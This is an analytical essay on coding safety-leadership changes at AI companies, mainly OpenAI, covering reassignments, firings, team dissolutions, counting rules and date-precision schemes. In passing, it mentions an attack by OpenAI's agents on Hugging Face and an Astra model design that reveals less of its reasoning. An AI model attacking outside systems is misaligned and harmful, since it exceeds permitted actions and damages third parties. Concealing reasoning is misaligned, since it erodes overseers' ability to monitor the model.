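The second rule is to classify events by what is visible, not by hidden motives. Goemans and colleagues do not judge the "real" intention behind an assassination. They code the coups against Salvador Allende in Chile and Mohammad Mossadegh in Iran as irregular exits rather than foreign removals because domestic forces carried them out, whatever role other governments played. They explain their choices in disputable cases in a file of case descriptions about 500 pages long.

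However, the distinction between regular and irregular exits depends on public rules of succession, and companies have few of these for safety staff. One exception is OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members serve one-year terms and can leave at the end of a term without resigning or being dismissed. A head of Preparedness has no fixed term or succession rules. Countries also nearly always have a leader, whereas a company can leave a safety post empty, divide it between teams or abolish it.

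### Mądry's move from Preparedness

Aleksander Mądry set up OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2023. In July 2024 OpenAI's leadership told staff that he would move to research on reasoning. The Information's *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry* (2024) made the move public the following week. On 23 July Sam Altman wrote on X that Mądry was working on a new and very important research project (Reuters, *OpenAI reassigns AI safety leader Madry, The Information reports*, 2024). The move counts as a quiet role change because OpenAI did not announce it publicly when it happened.

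Everyone agrees that Madry stayed at OpenAI and stopped running Preparedness, but accounts differ on what the move meant. OpenAI said that he would have a "bigger role" in the research organisation. A person who had seen the internal announcement told The Information that the new job looked much less prominent than the old one. CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* cited sources who said that OpenAI had removed him from the role, but also reported the company's assurance that he would still work on core AI safety.

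Under Parrino's rule, the classification depends on what "removed" means. If it means that the company forced Mądry from his position, the exit counts as forced under the first step. If not, the second step exempts him because he accepted another position within the firm. The typology above partly avoids this problem. Mądry did not leave, and the evidence suggests that the company made the decision, though CNBC's account includes nothing from him. His entry is therefore an imposed reassignment, with a note that his own view is missing.

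Verdict, a technology news site, reported that Mądry was handing over his duties temporarily, and Reuters wrote that Candela and Lilian Weng would run the team "in the meanwhile". A coder working that week could reasonably have recorded the change as a temporary absence. By April 2025 Candela had taken the post and left it, and Mądry had not returned, which justifies changing the entry to a permanent move. The old code should stay in a change log because it was reasonable in 2024.

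CNBC also noted that OpenAI moved Mądry less than a week before a group of Democratic senators wrote to Altman about safety. The letter could have caused the move only if OpenAI knew it was coming, and nothing in CNBC's report indicates that OpenAI knew.

### Beiermeister's dismissal

On 10 February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content on ChatGPT. According to CNN, OpenAI fired her on the grounds that she had discriminated against a male employee. She told the Journal that the accusation was "absolutely false". OpenAI said her firing was unrelated to any issue she had raised at the company.

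Both sides accept that OpenAI dismissed her, so the event is a dismissal, but the reason for it is unclear. The word "after" in the Journal's account establishes only the order of events, and a person can oppose a product and then lose her job for another reason. But a company that wanted to remove a critic would also have an incentive to give a different reason. CNN's account contains no evidence that would settle the question.

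The categories used for chief executives would not help much here. Gentry and colleagues would code this as dismissal for personal conduct if they accepted OpenAI's account. Their scheme has no category for dismissal over a policy disagreement, so a coder who believed that explanation could not record it. CNN called her one of OpenAI's top safety executives but gave no job title. A coder would need to find out whether she led a team or had authority under the Preparedness Framework before including her in a main list.

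### The October 2026 firings

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* traced the firings to a leak inquiry. On 1 September, The Information had published a story about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that supposedly made the model more powerful but showed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's investigators suspected the three of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and asked to see their phones. A week later the company called each of them to a 2 p.m. meeting and dismissed them.

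OpenAI said that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns. All three deny sharing confidential information with outsiders, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. They had spent their last months at OpenAI pressing for more cooperation between companies on safety, and had warned colleagues about model designs that would be harder for people to monitor. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes Balesni as believing that OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

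The researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for the firings. Korbak said the company accused him of breaching trust by dealing with a third party through unsanctioned channels. He and Balesni both said leaders cited their use of disappearing messages on the app Signal. Wang said the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email, which she called a mistake she had reported immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself and that the use of Signal was not the only reason for the firings.

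Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argued that the explanations looked like pretexts because OpenAI gave different reasons in simultaneous meetings. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but an employer can find different faults in different people through one inquiry, and might well act on them all at once. The Journal's reporting makes it likely that a real leak inquiry came before the firings. It does not establish that any of the three leaked anything, and OpenAI has not said publicly what information they mishandled.

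The two explanations also overlap. OpenAI had appointed Korbak to work with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on METR's inquiry into an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help. Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. So the same conversations could be both safety work and, in the company's view, a breach of its rules. If a column allowed only one cause, the coder would have to choose between them.

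None of the three is known to have headed a team or had a formal role in framework decisions, so they belong on a list based on public standing, not the main one. Each person should have a separate row on any list, with a shared label for the incident, because readers may otherwise mistake three results of one inquiry for three independent dismissals.

### Stated reasons or observable changes

One approach to these cases is to code the reason the company gave. The company knows why it acted, its statement is usually on record, and two coders who read it will probably agree. Reasons can also be informative. Gentry and colleagues found that dismissals for personal conduct were not meaningfully related to a firm's performance, so combining them with other dismissals would obscure how those relate to performance. Similarly, readers should be able to distinguish a head of safety who lost her job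 for bullying from one who lost it for opposing a release.

The alternative is to code only what changed and to enter each reason as a claim, with the name of whoever made it.

| Person | Observable change | OpenAI's account | Competing account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | Moved from Preparedness to research | A bigger role in research | A less prominent role, according to an unnamed person |
| Beiermeister | Dismissed | Discrimination against a male employee | She calls the accusation false |
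| Korbak, Balesni and Wang | Dismissed | Mishandling of sensitive information | They say that OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety |

A list based on the reasons OpenAI gave would show that none of these five people lost a role because of a dispute over safety, while a list based on the reasons the people themselves gave would show that three did. The second column is the same in both cases, and it is the one that matters for comparing personnel changes with framework revisions because it shows who held authority and who no longer did.

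Recording a single cause for a departure can mislead even when the stated reason is true. Best Buy dismissed Brian Dunn in 2012 for personal conduct, but sales had been falling for months, and Gentry and colleagues suggest that the board might have been more lenient if the business had been doing well. Many of the conduct cases in their database could be classified correctly only after more information became public, sometimes long after the departure. When coverage changed, they used the most recent account. For safety leaders, it would be wiser to keep every account with its date, because a change in a company's explanation is useful evidence.

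Coding only observable changes also has a weakness, because sometimes the only evidence of who made the decision is someone's claim. Mądry's case is one example, and another is OpenAI's use of the phrase "parted ways" on X for three people it had fired. A coder can grade the evidence by whether both sides agree on who decided, only one side has said, or nobody has. With that addition, the second approach is better for the main list. Readers who want to study motives can still sort the claims and see who made each one.

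### Whether a reassignment counts as much as an exit

A reassignment ends a person's authority in a role just as an exit does. OpenAI's first two heads of Preparedness both moved to other work inside the company. A list limited to exits would therefore miss two changes at the head of the team that drives the Preparedness Framework, both of which happened between the framework's first two versions.

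Someone who moves to another team can still advise their successor, and OpenAI told Obsolete that Candela would probably remain involved in preparedness in some capacity. Someone who leaves the company takes that knowledge with them, but may feel freer to criticise the company in public. Exits should therefore weigh more than reassignments in a count of lost expertise, but the two should weigh the same in a count of changes in authority, with a column showing whether the person stayed. Counting a reassignment as half an exit would be falsely precise, because there is no evidence on which to base the fraction.

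Some internal moves should not count. A head of safety promoted to a job that includes oversight of the same team may have gained authority. The company's description of the job as a "bigger role" is not enough to establish this, so the coder needs to know which decisions the person could make before and after the move. The coder could also count one loss twice when someone is moved first and resigns later, as Joshua Achiam did.

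## When a safety team is dissolved, merged or renamed

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, and OpenAI denied it. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological risk and for cybersecurity. The dispute was about whether that arrangement still amounted to a team. Reorganisations like this can move many people at once, so a codebook needs a way to decide whether a team has ended.

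### Five tests of whether a team still exists

A coder can check a team's name, members, mandate, reporting line and resources.

A team's name is its easiest feature to check, but a company can change it without changing much else. In March 2026 OpenAI renamed its product division "AGI Deployment", according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, and Fidji Simo stayed in charge. A coder who relied on names would record that one division had ended and another had started.

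The test of members is whether most of the people still work together. It needs a threshold, such as half the team, and a time limit, because every team loses people eventually.

A team's mandate, the duty the company gave it, can outlast the team. On 1 September 2026, about a month after the reported end of its Preparedness team, OpenAI designated Astra as its first model to meet the Critical cybersecurity threshold under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI was therefore still applying the framework, whether or not the team still existed.

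A team can continue when its head starts reporting to someone new. If its members no longer report to the same head, it has probably ended, even if they all do the same work as before.

Resources are the staff, money and computing power that a team controls. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to Superalignment in 2023 but reportedly did not keep the promise, so by this test the team was weaker than announced long before it closed. Companies seldom publish team budgets, so this entry will usually be "unknown".

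These tests can give different results for the same team, as they do for OpenAI's Preparedness team. OpenAI still used the team's name in August 2026 and still applied the framework, so the team passes on name and mandate. Nobody appears to have lost a job, but Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run the team, moved to work on AI that improves itself. OpenAI said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. It named no separate head of Preparedness, so the team seems to fail on reporting line. It is unclear whether most members still work together.

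A team is dissolved when it stops being a separate unit, so the most relevant tests are members and reporting line. A codebook can record a dissolution when a team fails both tests, and a possible dissolution when it fails one and the other is unclear. Preparedness would then be a possible dissolution, with OpenAI's denial noted beside it. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states the dissolution as fact. The entry is dated 16 August, two days before OpenAI's denial, so anyone who copied it would miss the dispute.

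The code should also be easy to reverse, because OpenAI divided its preparedness work between teams in 2025 and later hired Scandinaro to run a Preparedness team.

### Four teams that ended

The table applies the tests to three OpenAI teams and to Meta's Responsible AI team, which worked to make the company's AI products safer and fairer.

| Test | Superalignment, May 2024 | AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Mission Alignment, February 2026 | Responsible AI (Meta), November 2023 |
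|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Members | Both leaders left; others joined other teams or left | Leader left; others joined other teams | Seven staff joined other teams; leader took a new post | Joined other groups |
| Mandate | Alignment research continued elsewhere | No clear successor | Partly continued in the leader's new post | Spread across the company |
| Reporting line | No head of its own | No head of its own | No head of its own | No head of its own |
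| Resources | Never received the promised computing power | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

All four count as dissolutions because each team's members dispersed and no longer had their own head. The teams differ most on mandate, which is also what the companies and their critics disagree about most.

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment after Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever left in May 2024. The company said it was integrating the group's work more deeply into its research. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", a line quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can spread alignment researchers across its research staff and still give their work low priority. OpenAI kept doing alignment research and had a head of alignment in 2026, but the missing computing power supports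 Leike's complaint.

Miles Brundage's resignation in October 2024 ended OpenAI's AGI Readiness team. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research outside the industry. Brundage, whose job had been to advise the company on its readiness for AGI, wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, placed his exit in a longer run of departures. Two months before Brundage resigned, Daniel Kokotajlo had told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. Such influence would make it harder for a team to give unwelcome advice. But Kokotajlo was explaining earlier departures, and he could not speak to the reasons for all of them. AGI Readiness is the clearest case of a lost mandate because its advisory role had no clear successor.

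The end of Mission Alignment looks milder, because the staff and their leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed at OpenAI. The Next Web still included it in a "pattern of disbandments". Mission Alignment seems not to have been Superalignment's successor, although The Next Web called it that and Gizmodo thought it seemed to be one, because Superalignment did technical research and Mission Alignment promoted the company's mission. Sam Altman announced Achiam as leader of the new team on 25 September 2024, four months after Superalignment closed.

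Çıtak (2026), in *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety*, wrote that OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment "on Wednesday" (11 February), citing Platformer. But Platformer had reported only that this happened "in recent weeks", so OpenAI may have disbanded the team in January.

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to its generative AI group. The company said they would continue to support responsible AI work elsewhere at Meta. It is unclear whether the move reduced their influence. People in a product group answer to managers who have to ship the product, but specialists who sit beside the engineers may catch problems sooner.

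Journalists have also counted OpenAI's dissolutions differently. Gizmodo called the end of Mission Alignment the "second dissolution", leaving out AGI Readiness. In July 2026 The Next Web listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. In August it called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness, leaving out Mission Alignment. A complete list would have three dissolutions and a disputed fourth.

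### OpenAI's July 2026 reorganisation

On 10 July 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI was combining its safety and research teams and that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarised the report, which drew on a memo to staff from Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer.

OpenAI's safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, previously vice president of research and head of alignment, in the new post of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams there, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while the company looked for a permanent successor to Heidecke.

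Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng as head of safety systems in 2024. His work included testing models for the dangerous capabilities that the Preparedness Framework covers. He told staff in the week of 6 July that he was leaving, and *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (aidatumpoint) gave his leaving date as the end of July.

Press accounts differ on who replaced Heidecke. The summary of Jackson Chen's Engadget story says an executive in charge of both research and safety would replace the role, which suggests Glaese. PYMNTS names Jain as interim head. Jain took over Heidecke's post, while Glaese gained authority over the safety teams as a whole, so a coder should record the two changes separately.

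The order of events is also unclear. The subheading of The Next Web's July article puts the reorganisation after Heidecke's exit, but its first sentence puts it before, as do PYMNTS and aidatumpoint. If the reorganisation came first, Heidecke may have left because of the merger; if the exit came first, OpenAI may have reorganised in response to the vacancy. None of these accounts gives a separate date for the merger, so the order remains provisional.

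The July merger may also have changed less than the headlines suggested. According to The AI Daily Brief, safety had already moved into the research organisation under Mark Chen in March. If so, the July change mainly put Glaese between the safety teams and Chen, and a coder dating when safety stopped being separate from research should choose March. One newsletter is weak evidence for that date, but The Next Web also wrote that July was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

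### An earlier say or an independent check

Mark Chen justified the merger by writing that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He said that integration would give safety "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". A team that first sees a model shortly before launch can ask for a delay or extra safeguards, but by then it is late to change the training. Safety staff who work alongside researchers can object before the training plan is settled.

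The Next Web gave another argument for spreading risk work across teams. A central group can become a place where colleagues file warnings and then ignore them, partly because the group's members are not close to the models. Many security departments have moved their specialists into engineering teams for this reason.

Critics of the merger worry that when safety and research disagree, a safety team inside research will have less power to delay or block a product than one that reports separately, because it is less independent. Aidatumpoint therefore treated the new reporting line as more important than Heidecke's exit. The safety teams report to Glaese, and she reports to Mark Chen, whose organisation develops the models. Glaese has led alignment, so she probably understands the safety teams' concerns, but she still has to take them to the head of research.

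Each side can cite OpenAI's decision in August to slow work on its next model because of the model's cyber capabilities. The decision shows that safety concerns could still delay a model after the merger. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, which could have come from safety staff inside research or from people outside it, and the company might have done the same under the old structure.

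Integration may help safety staff influence a model during training, while independence helps them stop a launch that others want. OpenAI could have both benefits if people outside research kept the power to stop a launch. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether a model's protections are sufficient, and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. This wording does not commit the company to sending every such decision to either body.

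On 16 November, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors do not work for Mark Chen, which answers part of the critics' objection, but a four-month pilot is a weak substitute for a permanent internal check.

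### The post and the structure after July

OpenAI kept a head of safety after Heidecke left. On 18 August, a spokesperson denying the Preparedness report called Jain "our head of safety", without "interim". She may have received the job permanently, or the spokesperson may have used a looser title, as headlines had done for Heidecke. In October, Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired, wrote that he had been called into a meeting with "OpenAI's head of safety", without naming the person. The Indian Express reproduced his post in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

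OpenAI does not appear to have announced a permanent appointment by the end of November. Jain's entry should therefore say that she became interim head in July 2026 and that her status after 18 August is uncertain.

The teams below her kept changing. In August Axios cited a Wired report that the teams overseeing alignment for OpenAI's most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization". Preparedness had reportedly been split at the end of July. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* said that decision came days after OpenAI disclosed its models' attack on Hugging Face. The Next Web noted that the order of events did not prove a connection. Its main worry was that no single team now had a view of all the risks.

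The Preparedness change also affects formal authority. The Head of Preparedness can propose updates to the Frontier Governance Framework, and after Scandinaro moved, that power either passed to someone OpenAI has not named or went unused. Anyone compiling a list of leadership changes should record a possible vacancy from the end of July.

### One event or four

The July reorganisation included a merger, a departure, an interim appointment and a new title. Counting each change separately gives four events, but other counting rules give different totals.

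- One per decision: the merger and Glaese's title belong to one decision, and Heidecke's exit and Jain's appointment to another. The total is two, or one if his exit was part of the company's plan for the reorganisation.
- One per person: Heidecke lost a role, while Glaese and Jain gained authority, so the total is three.
- One per unit: Safety Systems got a new head and a new superior, which makes one event for that unit.

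The Preparedness change involves two more reported events, Scandinaro's move and the disputed dissolution. It could be a separate decision or a later step in the July plan.

| Counting rule | July reorganisation | With the Preparedness change |
|---|---|---|
| One per reported change | 4 | 6 |
| One per decision | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| One per person | 3 | 4 |
| One per unit | 1 | 2 |

Counting by unit gives two changes even if OpenAI is right that Preparedness still exists, because the team lost its head either way. A reader could therefore count anywhere from one to six changes in the weeks before OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules. Aidatumpoint called Heidecke the fifth or sixth senior safety leader to leave OpenAI in two years, "depending on how you count", and said the number mattered much less than the structure. Leaving the number uncertain is reasonable in a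 comment on one reorganisation, but not in a claim about clusters of departures.

The earlier dissolutions raise the same problem. Counting every reported change gives seven events for OpenAI's three closed teams: three dissolutions, the exits of Leike, Sutskever and Brundage, and Achiam's move to chief futurist. Counting people gives four, and counting units gives three. OpenAI closed Superalignment and AGI Readiness after their leaders resigned, so the resignations had already changed who held authority. But Achiam was still in his post when OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, so the dissolution itself removed his authority.

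Each rule has a weakness. Counting decisions comes closest to what most readers mean by an event, but outsiders often cannot tell who decided what. People are easier to identify, but counting everyone affected produces more events when a company fills a post than when it leaves the post empty. Jain's appointment adds an event that a vacancy would not have added. Counting units avoids this problem but treats the loss of both Superalignment leaders as one change. It also depends on how a company draws its organisation chart. PYMNTS wrote that OpenAI's "safety teams" moved under Glaese but did not say how many there were.

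The best main list would have one row for each person who lost authority, with a shared label for changes from the same reorganisation. Appointments and dissolutions would go in columns of that row. Heidecke would have one row for July, and Scandinaro would have another with a different label unless evidence showed both changes came from one plan. Leike and Sutskever would have separate rows with a shared label. Achiam would have a row for February but none for his later resignation. Where a team ends and its leader is unknown, the row can name the post instead.

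Researchers can then count rows to measure how many leaders a company has lost, or count labels to compare leadership changes with framework revisions. The merger would still have needed a row if Heidecke had stayed but could no longer object to a launch without going through Glaese.

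## The several dates of a single departure

Johannes Heidecke's exit from OpenAI has at least three possible dates. He told staff in the week of 6 July 2026, Wired reported the news on 10 July, and he left at the end of the month. A list with one date column can record only one of these, and different compilers may choose different dates.

### Seven dates and the questions they answer

A single change of leader can have as many as seven dates.

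| Date | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Decision | What could the person or the company have been reacting to? |
| Notice | When did the other side learn of the decision? |
| Loss of authority | Who could approve, delay or block something on a given day? |
| Internal announcement | When could colleagues respond? |
| Public announcement | When could journalists, politicians and customers respond? |
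| Last working day | When did the company lose the person's knowledge? |
| Successor's start | How long was the post empty? |

The effective date is the day on which the person stopped exercising the role, so it matches the loss of authority. The announcement date is the day on which the change first became public, from whatever source. The reporting lag is the difference between them:

reporting lag = announcement date − effective date

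The reporting lag is positive if the public heard about the change after it happened, and negative if someone announced it in advance. If Heidecke kept his authority until 31 July, the lag was −21 days.

Few cases have all seven dates. Someone who moves to another team has no last working day at the company. In a dismissal, several of the dates can fall on the same afternoon, as probably happened when OpenAI fired the three safety researchers.

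The last working day is often the easiest date to find, but it can be a poor guide to when someone's authority ended. A head of safety who has given notice may keep her title for two months while her deputy makes the decisions. Without evidence of who decided what, a list-maker can say only that she lost her authority between giving notice and leaving.

### Candela's move from Preparedness

Joaquin Quiñonero Candela made his move public himself on 14 April 2025, when he wrote on LinkedIn that "three weeks ago" he had become an intern on a team working on healthcare uses of AI. Exactly three weeks earlier was 24 March, a Monday and therefore a likely day to start a new job. Obsolete reported the move on 15 April.

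| Event | Date | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| Sandhini Agarwal starts leading the Safety Advisory Group | About 15 February 2025 | Possible partial loss of authority for Candela |
| Candela becomes an intern | About 24 March 2025 | Effective date |
| Candela posts on LinkedIn | 14 April 2025 | Announcement date |
| Obsolete reports the move | 15 April 2025 | First press report |
| Candela starts leading recruiting | Between 15 April and 28 December 2025 | Later move, outside safety |
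| OpenAI hires Dylan Scandinaro to run Preparedness | February 2026 | Successor's start |

The reporting lag is about 21 days. Counting from the press report would make it 22, but a change is public once outsiders can read a LinkedIn post about it, even if few people notice.

The February date could make the lag much longer. In mid-April an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that the company had recently consolidated "all governance" under the Safety Advisory Group, which Agarwal had led for two months. If this took decisions away from Candela, he lost part of his authority around 15 February, 58 days before his post. But the spokesperson did not say that Agarwal had taken over anything from Candela, and Candela was still helping with the new framework. The better choice is to keep 24 March as the effective date and mention the February change in a note.

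Later reports can obscure the date further. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (December 2025) reported that Candela had moved to lead recruiting "earlier this year", which left Preparedness without a dedicated permanent head. The article does not mention the internship, so someone who relied on it would think that he ran Preparedness until he took the recruiting job, and could date the vacancy as much as nine months too late. A list of safety leaders does not need a separate row for the recruiting job.

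OpenAI was still advertising for a Head of Preparedness when that article appeared on 28 December. If Scandinaro started in the month OpenAI hired him, the role went 314 to 341 days without a dedicated holder. Neither Candela's post nor the spokesperson's statement, as Obsolete quoted them, gives the day Candela decided to move or the day he told his colleagues.

### Sutskever, Weng and Turner

Ilya Sutskever lost his authority in stages. In November 2023, he and other OpenAI directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Altman returned within days, and Sutskever lost his board seat the same month. He announced his departure from the company about six months later, on 14 May 2024. Until then he formally remained chief scientist and co-leader of Superalignment, but he had "barely been visible", according to *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024).

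It is unclear how much say he kept over safety work in those months, since he may still have been running his team while out of public view. Losing his board seat did reduce his power, because he could no longer vote to dismiss the chief executive. A board seat is a general office, so losing it would not count as a separate safety leadership change, but it does give a reason to suspect that his authority over Superalignment also ended before May. The list-maker should therefore record that that authority ended between November 2023 and 14 May 2024.

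Hetzner's article also shows how people can date earlier departures too close to a later announcement. He dated Daniel Kokotajlo's exit to April and William Saunders's to "earlier this year", but the article reproduces a post in which Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, says both men left "over the last week or so" along with Sutskever and Jan Leike. A list based on the post would show four departures in about a week, while one based on Hetzner's own text would show two.

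Obsolete reports only that Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI, "left in November" 2024. "Left" should mean her last working day, but reporters also use it for the day someone announces an exit. People often announce their departure a week or so ahead, so the two dates could fall in different months. On this evidence, a list-maker should enter November for her last day and leave the announcement date blank until a source gives it.

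Some accounts date the departure of Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, to June 2026, and others to July. NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company* reports that he quit in June. NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026), published in October, mentions only that he announced his resignation in July. The OECD files *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) under 15 July.

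These accounts are compatible, because Turner resigned in June and publicly explained why on 15 July. The June date seems to come from Turner himself, since Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*, a Romanian news report, attributes it to what he told Business Insider.

*Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) mentions a message Turner posted to colleagues on his last day, but does not give the date. Turner wrote that he began to think about leaving in February, when he realised that Google would probably let the Pentagon use its AI for any lawful purpose. The press reported the deal on 27 April, and he found he could not do any more work. He dated the essay 15 July on his website and called himself unemployed in it, so he had left by then. "Quit in June" could mean that he gave notice in June or that he stopped work in June. His last working day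 therefore fell between 1 June and 15 July, and the reporting lag was between 0 and 44 days.

His decision is hard to date too. He thought he would have stayed "a few more months" if Google had not signed, which suggests that the deal hastened a departure he was already considering. The summary at the top of NDTV's first article wrongly places the deal in June, although according to the article's text, the Pentagon confirmed it in early May. Anyone who copied the summary would put the deal and the resignation in the same month, though they were at least five weeks apart.

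Turner described himself as one of hundreds of research scientists at Google DeepMind. He belongs on a list based on public standing, but not on one limited to people who led a team or had formal authority.

### Date intervals and precision codes

Researchers who study armed conflict often have to date events from vague news reports. One of the field's main datasets, the Georeferenced Event Dataset of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), covers deadly violence around the world since 1989. The dataset gives each event an earliest possible date, a latest possible date and a code for how precise the date is (Högbladh 2026, *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook*).

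| Code | What the coder knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | The exact day |
| 2 | A range of 2 to 6 days |
| 3 | The week |
| 4 | A range of 8 to 30 days, or the month |
| 5 | A range longer than a month, up to one calendar year |

The first two entries form a date interval, from the earliest to the latest day the event could have happened, given the evidence. The code lets a reader sort or filter the list quickly, for example to keep only events the coder could date to within a week.

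ACLED, another conflict dataset, gives each event a single date and a code from 1 to 3 for its precision. According to R-universe, a site that hosts software for the statistical language R, code 1 means the actual date and code 2 means a specific week or weekend. The site lists code 3 as "Middle of week or weekend", which is hard to tell apart from code 2, so anyone borrowing the scale would have to check ACLED's own codebook.

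The UCDP format is better for safety leaders because it allows a lower and an upper limit on the reporting lag. But it would be worth adding a feature from ACLED, which automatically stores when each event was uploaded, separately from the date of the event. A similar column in a list of leadership changes would show which entries the list-maker added only after a claim about them had become popular.

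Högbladh's codebook also has rules for turning phrases into dates, so that coders reading the same report enter the same interval. "Recent weeks" means the three weeks before the report. Platformer reported on 11 February 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team "in recent weeks", which the rule would date to between 21 January and 11 February. "Late" in a month means from the 15th to the last day. If a coder treats "the end of July" the same way, Heidecke left between 15 and 31 July, and his reporting lag was between −5 and −21 days.

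Other rules would produce inaccurate dates for leadership changes. When a report does not say when an event happened, UCDP coders enter the three days up to and including the day of the report. That may work for battles, which news agencies tend to cover quickly. For Candela, the same rule would have given 13 to 15 April, about three weeks too late, because no reporter covered his job change when it happened.

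The codebook has no rule for "three weeks ago". Its closest rule, for "a fortnight ago", covers all 14 days up to and including the day of the report. The same logic would give 25 March to 14 April for Candela, which leaves out 24 March, the most likely day. A better rule would allow for rounding. Someone who says "three weeks" probably means two and a half to three and a half weeks, or 18 to 24 days, which gives 21 to 27 March. Allowing for rounding in the same way puts the start of Agarwal's leadership between about 1 February and 1 March 2025.

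The four main cases are dated below using that rule and the UCDP scale. Each interval is for the effective date where there is evidence of it, and otherwise for the last working day.

| Change | Earliest day | Latest day | Code | Announcement date | Reporting lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candela leaves Preparedness | 21 March 2025 | 27 March 2025 | 3 | 14 April 2025 | 18 to 24 days |
| Sutskever stops leading Superalignment | 1 November 2023 | 14 May 2024 | 5 | 14 May 2024 | 0 to 195 days |
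| Weng leaves OpenAI | 1 November 2024 | 30 November 2024 | 4 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Turner leaves Google DeepMind | 1 June 2026 | 15 July 2026 | 5 | 15 July 2026 | 0 to 44 days |

Sutskever and Turner have the same code even though Sutskever's interval is more than four times as long. The intervals should therefore be used for calculations and the codes only for sorting.

Sutskever's interval also spans two calendar years. UCDP coders may not extend a phrase such as "past 3 months" into the previous calendar year. That rule may suit a dataset used to count deaths by year, but here it would exclude November and December 2023, when his position changed most.

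Two more columns would help, one for a best estimate of the date and one for the publication date of each source. Högbladh's codebook requires a low, a high and a best estimate for deaths, but for dates it has only the two ends of the range. A best estimate is useful when the evidence favours one day, as it does for 24 March in Candela's case. UCDP also records publication dates, and enters 1 January 1753 when one is missing. Leaving the cell empty would be safer, because a reporting lag calculated from that placeholder would be about minus 270 years.

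### Effective date or announcement date

The effective date is the right one for claims about who held authority, including most comparisons with framework revisions. A person who stopped running a team on 24 March could not approve anything as its head on 1 April, even though nobody outside the company knew she had left.

The announcement date is better for claims about public pressure, such as a claim that criticism of a departure led a company to change its rules, because people can criticize a departure only once they know about it. Journalists could not write about Candela's move, and senators could not ask about it, before 14 April.

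Pressure from inside a company can start before a departing employee's objections are public. On his last day, Turner posted a message in an internal channel challenging a claim by Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, that the company's AI principles had not changed. Many colleagues replied that they were disappointed, according to *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. If he left in June, staff were discussing his objections at least two weeks before the public could read them. A claim about pressure from employees needs the date of the internal announcement.

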